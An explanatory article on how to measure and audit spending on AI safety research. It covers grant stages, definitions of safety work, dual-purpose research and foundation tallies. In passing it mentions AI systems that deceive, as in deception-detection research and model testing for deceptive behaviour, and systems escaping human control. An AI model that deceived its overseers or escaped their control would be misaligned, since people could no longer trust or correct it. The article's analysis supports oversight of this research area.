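# Measuring and auditing spending on AI safety research

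## What a total of AI safety spending is supposed to measure

AI safety research is work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it and announce the money in press releases, blog posts and budget statements. Researchers, journalists and officials add up the announced amounts to estimate how much effort goes into the problem. Most of the difficulties in measuring this spending arise even with a single announcement.

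In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit that had started the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the sum into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. It is unclear from the headline figure how much safety research the grant will pay for. About a third of the money may never arrive, and a small part of the base will go to researchers elsewhere and to infrastructure that the field shares. Resolution also doesn't say over what period it will spend the money. Coefficient Giving's own update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, still puts the grant at the full $160 million, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) calls the whole sum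 a commitment.

The announcement doesn't say how many years Resolution's grant covers, which matters as much as the grant's conditions. Two other large grants in Coefficient Giving's update run for two and three years. As far as the announcement shows, the grant could pay for $80 million of work a year if Resolution receives the full amount and spends it over two years, or $36 million a year if it receives only the base amount and spends it over three.

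Even an agreed dollar total measures spending on research rather than how much research it produces. Resolution plans to pay well above non-profit and academic norms, so a million dollars there will buy fewer researcher-years than in a university department. The higher pay may be worth it, but a dollar total cannot show whether it is.

### What the money is for and who provides it

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and, at the extreme, systems that escape human control) and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) lists areas of research on these risks, including oversight of systems that can produce false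 but convincing output, reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, methods for understanding a model's inner workings, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Alignment research is one part of the field. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. People disagree about which research counts as AI safety, and a spending total varies considerably with the definition used.

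Foundations and individual donors are the first group of payers. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and donors enriched by Anthropic's stock-market listing may add much more.

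Governments fund AI safety mostly through research grants and through safety or security institutes. Britain's AISI, for example, tests the most powerful models before their release. On 24 October 2026 the British government said it would invest an additional £120 million in the institute, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The report does not split the sum between research and the institute's other work.

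AI companies pay for safety research mainly by employing their own teams and giving them compute. This internal spending leaves no grant record, so outsiders depend on what a company chooses to disclose. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a set of public measures that includes how the company allocates compute. Companies also support researchers elsewhere, sometimes with in-kind (non-monetary) contributions.

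One organisation can have several roles in AI safety spending. A funder pays for the work from its own resources. A performer, such as a university group, a non-profit or a company team, does the research. An intermediary may sit between them, receiving money and passing it on. The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 with backers including AISI, OpenAI and Microsoft, is an intermediary because it pools contributions and makes grants of up to £1 million. OpenAI is a performer when its own staff do safety research and a funder when it gives to the Alignment Project. Resolution is a performer that will act as an intermediary for the small part of its grant that it passes on. Anyone who adds up figures from these bodies has to choose one point at which to count the money, because otherwise a sum that passes through an intermediary can be counted twice.

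### One grant, four figures

Money also passes through stages. A pledge is a funder's public, non-binding statement that it will give money or resources. A commitment is a binding promise, such as a signed grant agreement or an approved budget. Disbursement is the transfer of money from funder to recipient, and expenditure is the performer's use of it on research.

In a hypothetical example, a foundation announces in January 2026 that it will give a university group $1 million over three years for research on detecting deception in AI models. In April the two sign an agreement that binds the foundation to pay $700,000; the remaining $300,000 depends on a review in 2027. The foundation transfers $400,000 in July. The group then takes two months to hire staff, and by the end of December it has spent $150,000 on salaries and compute. It passes the review the next year, and the work runs until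 the spring of 2029.

| Year | Pledge | Commitment | Disbursement | Expenditure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| 2027 | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| 2028 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| 2029 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose four people report on this grant for 2026. The foundation's press officer reports $1 million, its lawyer $700,000, its treasurer $400,000 and the university's accountant $150,000. All four figures are correct, though the largest is nearly seven times the smallest. In 2027 the press officer has nothing to report, and the accountant has the largest figure. The columns add up to the same total only over the whole life of the grant, and only because this grant went to plan. If the group had failed its review, the pledge column would still total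 $1 million, but each of the others would total $700,000.

Funding announcements seldom state which stage the money has reached, so the reader has to infer it from the wording. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, of February 2026, described over £27 million as "now available" for alignment research, which suggests that backers have promised that amount to the fund, the Alignment Project. The fund's own site describes over £27 million as awarded to more than 60 projects in its first round, which suggests that the fund has promised that amount to researchers. Neither word shows how much researchers have received or spent. The government's announcement includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, evidently the same gift that appears as a $7.5 million grant in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

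### Yearly flows and multi-year sums

A yearly flow, such as a laboratory's annual spending, is easy to confuse with a multi-year sum, which covers a whole grant or programme, because both are given in dollars. Coefficient Giving describes support of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The two sums are almost equal, but Redwood's comes to at least $35 million per year and Epoch's to just under $23 million.

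The longer the period a pledge covers, the more its total exceeds the amount given per year. The chipmaker Nvidia announced on 15 October 2026 that it would give British AI safety research $250 million in computing power. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in a student newspaper, describes this as $50 million a year for five years. Listing the full $250 million under 2026 beside another body's annual budget would therefore compare five years of support with one year of spending.

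In a field that grows quickly, the confusion also makes a whole total too large. Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are commitments, and many of its grants run for several years. Suppose, for illustration, that recipients spend every commitment in equal parts over three years, starting in the year of the grant. Expenditure in 2026 would then be a third of each year's commitments:

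($168 million + $351 million + $1,000 million) ÷ 3 ≈ $506 million.

That expenditure is about half of what the funder commits in 2026. The true spending pattern is surely less regular, which would change the ratio, but expenditure will stay below commitments as long as commitments keep rising. The two figures would converge if commitments stayed level for several years, and expenditure would be larger if commitments fell, since laboratories would still be spending older, larger grants.

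### What people use the totals for

What to count depends on the question the total is meant to answer. A common question is whether safety research keeps pace with capability research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. The natural way to answer it is to compare what those doing safety research spent in a given year with capability spending for the same year, measured at the same stage. Because such figures are scarce, some people count papers instead. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examines the same share for AI companies' publications. Papers are easier to find than budgets, but a company that publishes its safety findings and keeps its capability methods secret will appear to focus heavily on safety, whatever it spends.

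For a grantmaker choosing where the next grant should go, a laboratory's spending last year matters less than what other funders have already committed to pay it over the next two years. For Resolution, the useful facts are the $108 million base and the conditions on the rest.

Checking whether a funder kept a pledge requires an even narrower figure: how much of the pledge that funder disbursed, or spent if it does the work itself. A sector-wide total is nearly useless for this because one funder's increase can hide another's shortfall. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on aligning superintelligent AI. No one can check whether it kept that pledge without OpenAI's own records.

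The best-known spending target in the field has the same problem. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, a level they describe as comparable to funding for capabilities. If the rest of the budget is all capability work, a third for safety is one dollar for every two spent on capabilities. The proposal does not address private foundations, so even a very large rise in philanthropic giving would bring no company or government closer to meeting it. Its numerator is also broad, because the paper's list of research areas includes reducing bias and incorporating the values of the many populations that AI will affect, which a narrower count of safety research would leave out.

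Comparing a multi-year pledge with an annual budget can make the target look met when it is far off. If a company with an AI research budget of $9 billion a year pledges $3 billion for safety over five years, the pledge equals a third of one year's budget. But it averages $600 million a year, or 6.7 percent of the annual budget.

Forecasts and policy models need safety spending as an input, usually in the form of a safety share, the fraction of some larger amount that goes to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers during an 18-month run-up to AI that outperforms top human experts. The starting split is 50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety research and 45 percent customers. Gan labels these shares as assumed. Safety research builds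 up knowledge that lowers the risk of losing control of the AI, and the speed of learning at a safety share *s*, relative to the speed at 5 percent, is

y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%).

In Gan's model, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the dedicated share of compute from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. In the main case, customers give up enough compute to raise the share to 14.77 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 percent. Those probabilities are based on another group's risk judgments, and Gan presents them as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate.

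The share of compute assumed to go to safety work at present can reverse the result of Gan's model, which compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. The result depends on how much compute customers could use once the run-up is over. With a 5 percent starting share, customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute at that point. With an 18 percent starting share, the threshold rises to 91.1 percent, but at most 82 percent would be left for customers, so capability research is the better source however much they can use.

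Gan's 5 percent for safety is a share of all compute, including what customers use, so it cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's reported safety share, which covers only the compute the company used for AI research. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni from September 2026, puts Anthropic's share at about 6 percent in a sample week in July, a figure the company called conservative. In Gan's starting split, research of both kinds takes up 55 percent of all compute, so safety receives 5/55, or about 9 percent, of research compute, which is about one and a half times the share Anthropic reported.

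## Deciding which work counts as AI safety research

Anyone who adds up spending on AI safety research first has to decide which work to include, and that decision can change the total by more than most arithmetic mistakes would. For example, an overview of AI safety funding updated in January 2025 gives a low and a high estimate of how much academic institutions contribute. The low estimate, $220,000, includes only academics connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. The high estimate, $64 million, is about 290 times as large because it also includes academics outside the movement. Many of them work on subjects such as transparency and robustness (keeping a system reliable on unusual inputs), which may be only loosely related to the dangers of very advanced AI.

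The overview estimates about $1 million a year, on the grounds that funders from the effective altruism movement already pay for most academic safety groups. Under a broader definition of safety research, the same evidence could support a figure dozens of times larger.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The narrowest definition in common use covers only research on extreme risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The funding overview uses this definition and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. Its author considers research on extreme risks more neglected and, in the long term, more important. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a tally from 2017, similarly added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly work to reduce existential risk. This approach is practical because there are few such organisations and they state their aims.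 But it excludes a university group that makes image classifiers more reliable and never mentions extinction, even if the group's methods later prove useful.

A broader definition covers technical work to prevent large-scale harm of any origin. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be easy to misuse on a large scale. This is broader than alignment, because a model that behaves as its developer intended can still help a criminal. It includes robustness, tests for dangerous capabilities, and "unlearning", which means deliberately making a model worse at dangerous tasks. Delaney and colleagues exclude much other work that they think may reduce risk: fixing systems already in use, making models harder to steal, and using AI to strengthen defences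 against cyberattacks. They wanted to know what AI companies were researching so that other funders could avoid duplicating it, and a definition limited to model development suits that purpose.

The widest definitions include security, ethics, biosecurity and resilience. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) use "resilience" to mean technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a new research non-profit, STABL, treats alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences and resilience as the most neglected part. It argues that people and institutions change more slowly than AI capabilities improve, so much of the protection has to come from outside the model.

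Ethics research could also be included, because work on mass unemployment, autonomous weapons or political deepfakes could bear on extreme risks if those developments made societies unstable or wars more likely. Biosecurity qualifies because AI may help people make biological weapons, and a defence against an engineered virus works whether or not an AI helped to design it. The main argument against counting biosecurity in full is that much of the work would be worth doing without AI, so a large biosecurity budget is weak evidence that anyone is responding to AI.

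A funder looking for neglected research on loss of control needs the narrow definition, while a government assessing how well prepared the country is needs something close to the widest. Comparisons can mislead when totals use different definitions, or when a funder changes its definition between years. Suppose a foundation gives $50 million a year to technical safety and $30 million a year to biosecurity, and in the second year starts describing the biosecurity grants as AI resilience. Its reported AI safety giving rises by 60 percent even though its grants have not changed.

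### Classifying funders, organisations, projects and computing jobs

The larger the unit to which a definition is applied, the more unrelated work is counted. Counting all of a funder's grants is quickest, but it is accurate only for funders with a single cause. According to the funding overview, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had given away about $2.8 billion, of which about $336 million went to AI safety. Counting the full amount would have overstated its safety giving more than eightfold. A rough estimate of the relevant share removes most of that error. The overview's author judged that about two-thirds of the grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, concerned AI safety, and so counted about $4.3 million of the $6.67 million it granted in 2023.

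Classifying each recipient organisation takes more work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025. A breakdown of those grants assigns each organisation to one or two causes, based on its website. For each cause, the minimum estimate counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The maximum adds the full grants to organisations that have it as one of two causes, and the best guess is the midpoint.

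| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | $28,167,000 | $30,623,950 | $29,395,475 |
| Biosecurity | $2,254,000 | $2,879,000 | $2,566,500 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $30,000 | $292,000 | $161,000 |
| Various | $1,324,000 | $2,893,950 | $2,108,975 |
| Sum | $31,775,000 | $36,688,900 | $34,231,950 |

The breakdown's headline figure of $34 million is the fund's total allocation for the year. About $29.4 million of it, or 86 percent, went to AI, so treating the total as AI funding would overstate that funding by nearly $5 million. The accompanying text also overstates the total by $100,000, giving $34.33 million where the table adds up to $34.23 million.

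The maximum column counts each grant to a two-cause organisation in full under both causes, so it adds up to more than the fund gave. The minimum column leaves those grants out. Both sums differ from the true total by $2,456,950, which must be the amount that went to two-cause organisations. The minimum and maximum for AI differ by the same amount, so AI was one of the two causes for every one of these organisations. Taking the midpoint is equivalent to assigning half of each such grant to AI.

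The range for AI is narrow, from 82 to 89 percent of the fund's money, and the breakdown's author expected corrections to move any category by no more than a few percent. But the category covers AI as a cause, which is broader than AI safety research. In 2023, for example, the fund gave $882,000 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and $250,000 to the Campaign for Responsible AI, which is an AI organisation but campaigns rather than doing research. The $29.4 million is therefore better read as an upper limit on the fund's spending on safety research than as an estimate of it. An organisation's cause can also change, so the breakdown's author looked only at work from the previous two years. Many past recipients had recently moved into AI, and a label from 2020 would have put them in the wrong category.

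Classifying projects would separate the research from the campaigning, but many grants are not for specific projects. In 2023, Coefficient Giving granted $2.6 million to EleutherAI for interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, but it also granted $6.9 million to Epoch AI and $4 million to the Center for AI Safety for "general support". An analyst could classify the EleutherAI grant from its title, but would need to know how the other two recipients divided their budgets to classify their grants.

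The smallest unit anyone has proposed classifying is the computing job, a single task that runs on a company's chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log all the compute they use, with the chip-hours for each job and, for research jobs, the owner, the code and the datasets. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The method could classify two experiments by the same team differently. But it measures only compute, and some safety research needs little of it. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability methods without using the largest models. A log of computing jobs would miss most of the cost of a team that spends most of its money on salaries.

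### Research that makes models both safer and more capable

Dual-purpose work, which makes AI systems both safer and more capable, is hard to classify even with a complete record of projects or jobs. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also made chatbots far more helpful to customers. Delaney and colleagues, who see no clear boundary between safety and capability research, placed 31 of the 80 papers they counted in a category devoted to improving human feedback. Excluding that category as capability work would cut their count by 39 percent.

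Other areas have the same difficulty. Making a system more robust or reducing its false statements also makes it a better product, and interpretability can help engineers find out why a model fails at a task. Often nobody knows at the time of the grant which use will matter more, since people tend to apply research results in ways the researchers did not foresee.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule for counting mixed-purpose work can affect reported safety spending. A company spends $100 million on four projects. The first tests models for dangerous capabilities, which serves only safety. The second builds interpretability tools, mainly for safety, though the company's engineers also use them to debug training. The third trains models on human feedback, mainly to make them more useful. The fourth develops faster training methods, which serve only capabilities. The last column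 of the table uses a reviewer's judgment that 60 percent of the interpretability work and 40 percent of the human-feedback work is for safety.

| Project | Cost | Count all dual-purpose work | Count none | Count by main purpose | Count a fraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous-capability tests | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Interpretability tools | $20m | $20m | $0 | $20m | $12m |
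| Human-feedback training | $30m | $30m | $0 | $0 | $12m |
| Faster training methods | $40m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Safety total | $100m spent | $60m | $10m | $30m | $34m |

The company's safety share of its research spending can correctly be reported as 10 percent or 60 percent, depending on the rule used to classify the work. The share comfortably exceeds the one-third target that Bengio and colleagues proposed for AI companies under one rule, narrowly exceeds it under another, and falls short under the other two.

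Counting all dual-purpose work gives the largest amount of spending that could be helping safety. It is also the easiest rule to exploit, because companies can claim some safety benefit for most improvements to a model. Counting none of it leaves only work that a company has little commercial reason to do, so the result is useful as a minimum. But this rule excludes interpretability research done for safety if someone else found a commercial use for it.

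Counting work by its main purpose seems the natural compromise, and Delaney and colleagues do something similar when they put each paper in the single category that fits it best. But relabelling one project can change the total a lot. If the company in the example describes human-feedback training as mainly a safety project, its total doubles from $30 million to $60 million. It is also hard to write a rule based on purpose. One grant programme excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising a system's ordinary performance scores, but a critic pointed out that this wording might still admit tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

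Counting only a fraction of a project's spending avoids the jump in the total. Raising the safety fraction of the human-feedback project from 40 to 50 percent adds only $3 million. But no measurement shows whether 40 or 50 percent is right.

*Safetywashing* (2024) tries to make part of this judgment empirical by checking whether models' scores on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some safety property, rise with their general capabilities. If they do, developers will improve the score simply by building more capable models, so progress on the benchmark is poor evidence of separate safety work. The paper found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of general capabilities, which counts against any rule that relies on a researcher's description of a project's purpose. But the method can't determine what fraction of spending counts as safety research. For example, a correlation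 of 0.6 between a safety benchmark and general capabilities doesn't mean that 60 percent of the money spent on improving the score was capability spending.

### Turning labels into money: the Rio markers

Governments have faced the same problem for decades with foreign aid that is partly about climate change. Donor countries report their aid projects to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and tag them with labels called Rio markers. For climate, a project scores 2 if climate is a principal objective, meaning that the donor would not have undertaken the project in that form without that objective. It scores 1 if climate is a significant objective, meaning an explicit aim but not the main reason for the project, and 0 if it doesn't target climate. A solar power station built to cut emissions would score 2, while a rural road with larger drains to cope with heavier rain would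 probably score 1.

The markers describe a project's aims but do not specify an amount of money, so donors assign percentages to them when calculating the climate finance they report to the United Nations. Donors generally count the full cost of a project if climate is its principal objective. If climate is a significant objective, the European Union has counted 40 percent of the cost and Germany 50 percent, while some donors have counted all of it. A $10 million road with climate as a significant objective therefore adds $4 million, $5 million or $10 million to reported climate finance, depending on the donor.

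If the markers were applied to the invented AI company, safety would be a principal objective of the capability tests and the interpretability tools, and a significant objective of human-feedback training. The safety total would be $42 million if 40 percent of the spending on human-feedback training were counted, $45 million at 50 percent and $60 million at 100 percent.

The choice of percentage made much less difference to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose breakdown in effect counted 50 percent of the money for two-cause organisations as AI spending. That gave an AI total of $29.4 million, which would be $29.1 million at 40 percent and $30.6 million at 100 percent. Only 7 percent of the fund's money went to two-cause organisations, whereas half of the invented company's budget is dual-purpose. If real AI companies resemble the invented one, the rule for dual-purpose work matters far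 more for their internal spending than for philanthropic grants. Anthropic, for instance, has to choose such a rule before it can publish how its compute is divided.

The Rio system's best feature is that it keeps the label separate from the percentage. A reader who thinks 40 percent is too generous can recalculate the total at 20 percent if the donor has published the label and cost of every project. The labels are less reliable, because donors assign them to their own projects and benefit from a higher score. Researchers who re-read project descriptions have found climate labels on projects that had little to do with climate.

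### A definition designed to limit capability research

Some recent proposals define capability work instead of safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to slow AI development by restricting the compute that companies may use to make models more capable, through legislation or voluntary commitments. Such a restriction needs a standard definition of "capabilities activities", and they set three requirements for one. First, restricting the compute used for these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, it should still do so when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

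Classifying everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and keeps models available to outsiders, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They think the boundary around work that advances capabilities is too fuzzy to define exactly, and they would much rather restrict an activity that turns out not to speed up AI than exempt one that does.

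The preference makes sense for a limit. If the definition wrongly restricts a safety project, the company loses some useful research, though it can choose other safety work that is clearly exempt. But if it wrongly exempts a capability project, the company can keep moving compute into that exemption until the limit no longer slows anything. A rule that Anthropic adopted in November 2026 could create pressure to do this. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, but alignment, security and safety work are exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic decides which work is exempt.

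Dean and Larsen take the same approach in their plan for logging computing jobs. They count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In the invented portfolio, this rule would count no dual-purpose work as safety, so $90 million of the $100 million would count as capability spending. Overstating capability spending is the intended error when the aim is to limit capability research, but a measure of safety effort based on this rule would leave out a $20 million project whose main purpose was safety.

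Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure allocates 64 percent of a company's compute to capabilities research and 4 percent to other research. If one-eighth of the capabilities research were dual-purpose work done mainly for safety, that work would use 8 percent of all compute. Safety research would then account for as much as 12 percent, three times what the disclosure suggests. The example also allocates 4 percent to classifiers that detect misuse. That compute protects the public, but it runs a safeguard rather than studying one, so whether to count it as safety research is a separate decision.

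Treating all non-capabilities work as safety research would also be a mistake. Larsen and Dean (2026), the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, uses "safety research" and "non-capabilities R&D" interchangeably. But Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow product development, as well as narrow safety work, from counting as capabilities activity. A company that built a better billing page for its chatbot could therefore increase its non-capabilities total without doing any more safety research. Westover and Sheffield also suggest that regulators could remove either or both exemptions if they prove too hard to judge. Without the safety exemption, a company's safety work would count as capabilities activity, and the disclosure would no longer show how much safety work the company did.

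Activities that use little compute get little attention under the definition, which is reasonable when the aim is to limit compute. But when the aim is to measure safety effort, a small experiment could stay mislabeled even if its staff cost millions of dollars a year. A strict limit on compute could also change what research companies do. Interpretability work with some benefit for capabilities would have to compete with the training of stronger models for restricted compute, so a company might do less of it, or choose safety projects because they are easy to classify rather than likely to help.

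## Adding up grants from foundations and donors

Spending by foundations and donors is the easiest to add up, because many of them publish a list of their grants with the recipient, amount and date. Even so, reasonable choices about how to count the grants give totals for 2025 that are almost $180 million apart. Adding up the grants takes eight steps.

1. List the funders, including the less obvious ones. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page shows a $300,000 grant in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, yet the most detailed recent tally has no row for Packard.

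2. Collect the grant records and keep a dated copy, because databases change. According to the Ford Foundation's *Grants database FAQs*, a Ford grant appears after its first payment and stays only until the recipient has met its reporting requirements. Someone who counts Ford's 2025 grants in 2030 will probably find fewer than someone who counts them now.

3. Choose a date rule, meaning the event that places a grant in a particular year. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, while Coefficient announced $68 million over three years. Three payments of $22.7 million make $68 million, so Epoch has apparently listed the first year's money. The same grant adds $68 million to 2026 under a commitment rule and $22.7 million under a disbursement rule.

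4. Classify each grant under a stated definition of AI safety, with a stated rule for recipients that serve several causes.

5. Convert currencies at the rate for the date of the grant. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, reported as both $7.5 million and £5.6 million, implies a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the project's £27 million is about $36 million. Comparisons across years need an inflation adjustment too.

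6. Remove transfers between bodies on the list, which turns a gross total into a net total. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* page, from before the funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving, lists a $16 million grant in October 2024 to Longview, which directs donors' money to AI safety groups. Any part of it that Longview passed on as grants could appear in both bodies' figures.

7. Estimate what is missing, and label the estimate. Recipients' own announcements help here. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, had over $30 million in commitments for 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. But much of that may already be in the records of Coefficient and the other funders it names, so it can serve as a check on a funder-based tally but not as an addition to it.

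8. State a range, with the date of the data and the assumption behind each end.

### Two earlier tallies

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the 2017 tally, put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. The funding overview discussed in the previous section cites the tally for a 2017 total of about $9 million, but the tally doesn't contain that figure.

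The 2017 tally started from the budgets of the organisations doing the research and was meant to count money in the year the work took place. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded an early round of grants in 2015. The assumption was that recipients spent none of that money in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and 32 percent later. This gave a rough estimate of spending, which was feasible because the field was small, with just over 50 organisations running explicit AI safety programmes in 2016.

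The 2023 funding overview started from the funders instead. Its author picked out the AI safety grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy and several other funds, and removed Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting that money twice. For 2023, the overview gives about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or roughly $80 million in total.

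Its estimates for other sources add $65 million: $32 million for companies' own safety teams, $11 million for academic research, $2 million from smaller donors, and $10 million each for programmes from OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The total would be about $145 million, but it combines money at different stages. The Forum and OpenAI announced their programmes in October and December 2023, so researchers can have spent very little of that $20 million by the end of the year.

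These tallies don't form a single trend line because they assign multi-year grants to years differently. In 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million to a university centre for five years of work. The overview counts the full amount in 2021, whereas the 2017 method would have spread it over the five years.

### What the 2026 bulletin rests on

The most detailed recent tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, which runs a platform where donors fund projects publicly, compiled it mainly to help people looking for grants, and describes many of the numbers as best guesses. In the first edition, from mid-2026, the figures for 2025 add up to $554 million, including $400 million from Coefficient and $60 million from Longview. In the 1 November edition they add up to $566 million, with $9 million more for Coefficient, $5 million more for a fund called AISTOF and about $2 million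 less for the Long-Term Future Fund. Both editions came out after 2025 had ended, so the differences reflect revised records and estimates rather than new grants.

Coefficient accounts for 72 percent of the November total, so a 10 percent error in its figure would exceed the third-largest funder's entire contribution. Manifund calculated that figure, $409.3 million, by adding the 2025 grants in two of Coefficient's public databases: $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, and the second fund isn't confined to AI. The fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks in September 2026, apparently because Coefficient changed the date or category of some grants.

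The databases are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it will publish the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months. It withholds a few that publicity could endanger, sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first, and sometimes groups similar grants in one entry. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for grantees suggests that it normally publishes a grant once it has paid it, so a commitment can be missing from the database for some time.

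The databases are far from complete for the current year. By November 2026 the two databases listed $287 million for 2026, less than the $352 million that Coefficient committed in August alone. They were missing Resolution's $160 million and Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million. The databases have had time to catch up on 2025. For that year, Manifund counted 184 grants from the AI fund in its first edition and 189 in November. This small increase suggests that few late entries remain, but neither count includes grants that Coefficient will never publish.

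Coefficient itself reports $351 million in commitments for 2025, which is more than the AI fund's database shows but less than the two databases combined. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024. According to the letter, the $157 million covered more than 200 grants, but the AI fund's database lists only 189 for all of the fund's work that year. Grouped entries or unpublished grants could explain the difference. Replacing the bulletin's $409 million with Coefficient's $351 million would cut the 2025 total by a tenth, to $508 million.

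No public list of grants supports the $60 million figure for Longview. It comes from a post by a staff member, who wrote that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025. A later job advertisement gave a figure of over $75 million, but that covered all of Longview's causes, including nuclear weapons. The page for Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* mentions support for 18 organisations in the fund's first nine months but gives no amount. Longview offers the fund's disbursement report to prospective donors of more than $100,000, so a better figure exists, but outsiders can't check it.

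The first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave a figure of $10 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which Manifund derived from the $30 million the fund had raised over three years. A footnote adds that the fund had not reported how much it had given out. The figure therefore measures average annual income, not grants, and would be the same whether the fund spent all its money or kept half in reserve.

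In November the figure rose to about $15 million, matching an estimate in Trace, a grants database that Manifund also runs. Trace uses best guesses for funders that don't report. Individual grants are visible for only $1.75 million of AISTOF's 2025 giving, the part made through its Manifund account, which is one of several channels. For 2026, Trace estimates $25 million, while the bulletin gives $40 million, citing private communications.

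### Extrapolating from part of a year

The bulletin also lists expected giving for 2026, which totals about $1.85 billion, though much of that is based on plans. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, says it will give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare, and the bulletin counts the full $100 million. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is also an estimate based on announced intentions.

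Other entries start from actual giving in part of the year and scale it up. The general calculation is

estimated giving for the year = giving observed so far ÷ share of the year's giving that falls in that period.

Doubling a half-year figure to estimate a full year assumes that half of the year's grants fall in that period. Manifund did this for Longview in the first edition. The total on Longview's website for AI grants since 2018 rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Manifund doubled the increase to $354 million and rounded it to $350 million in the table.

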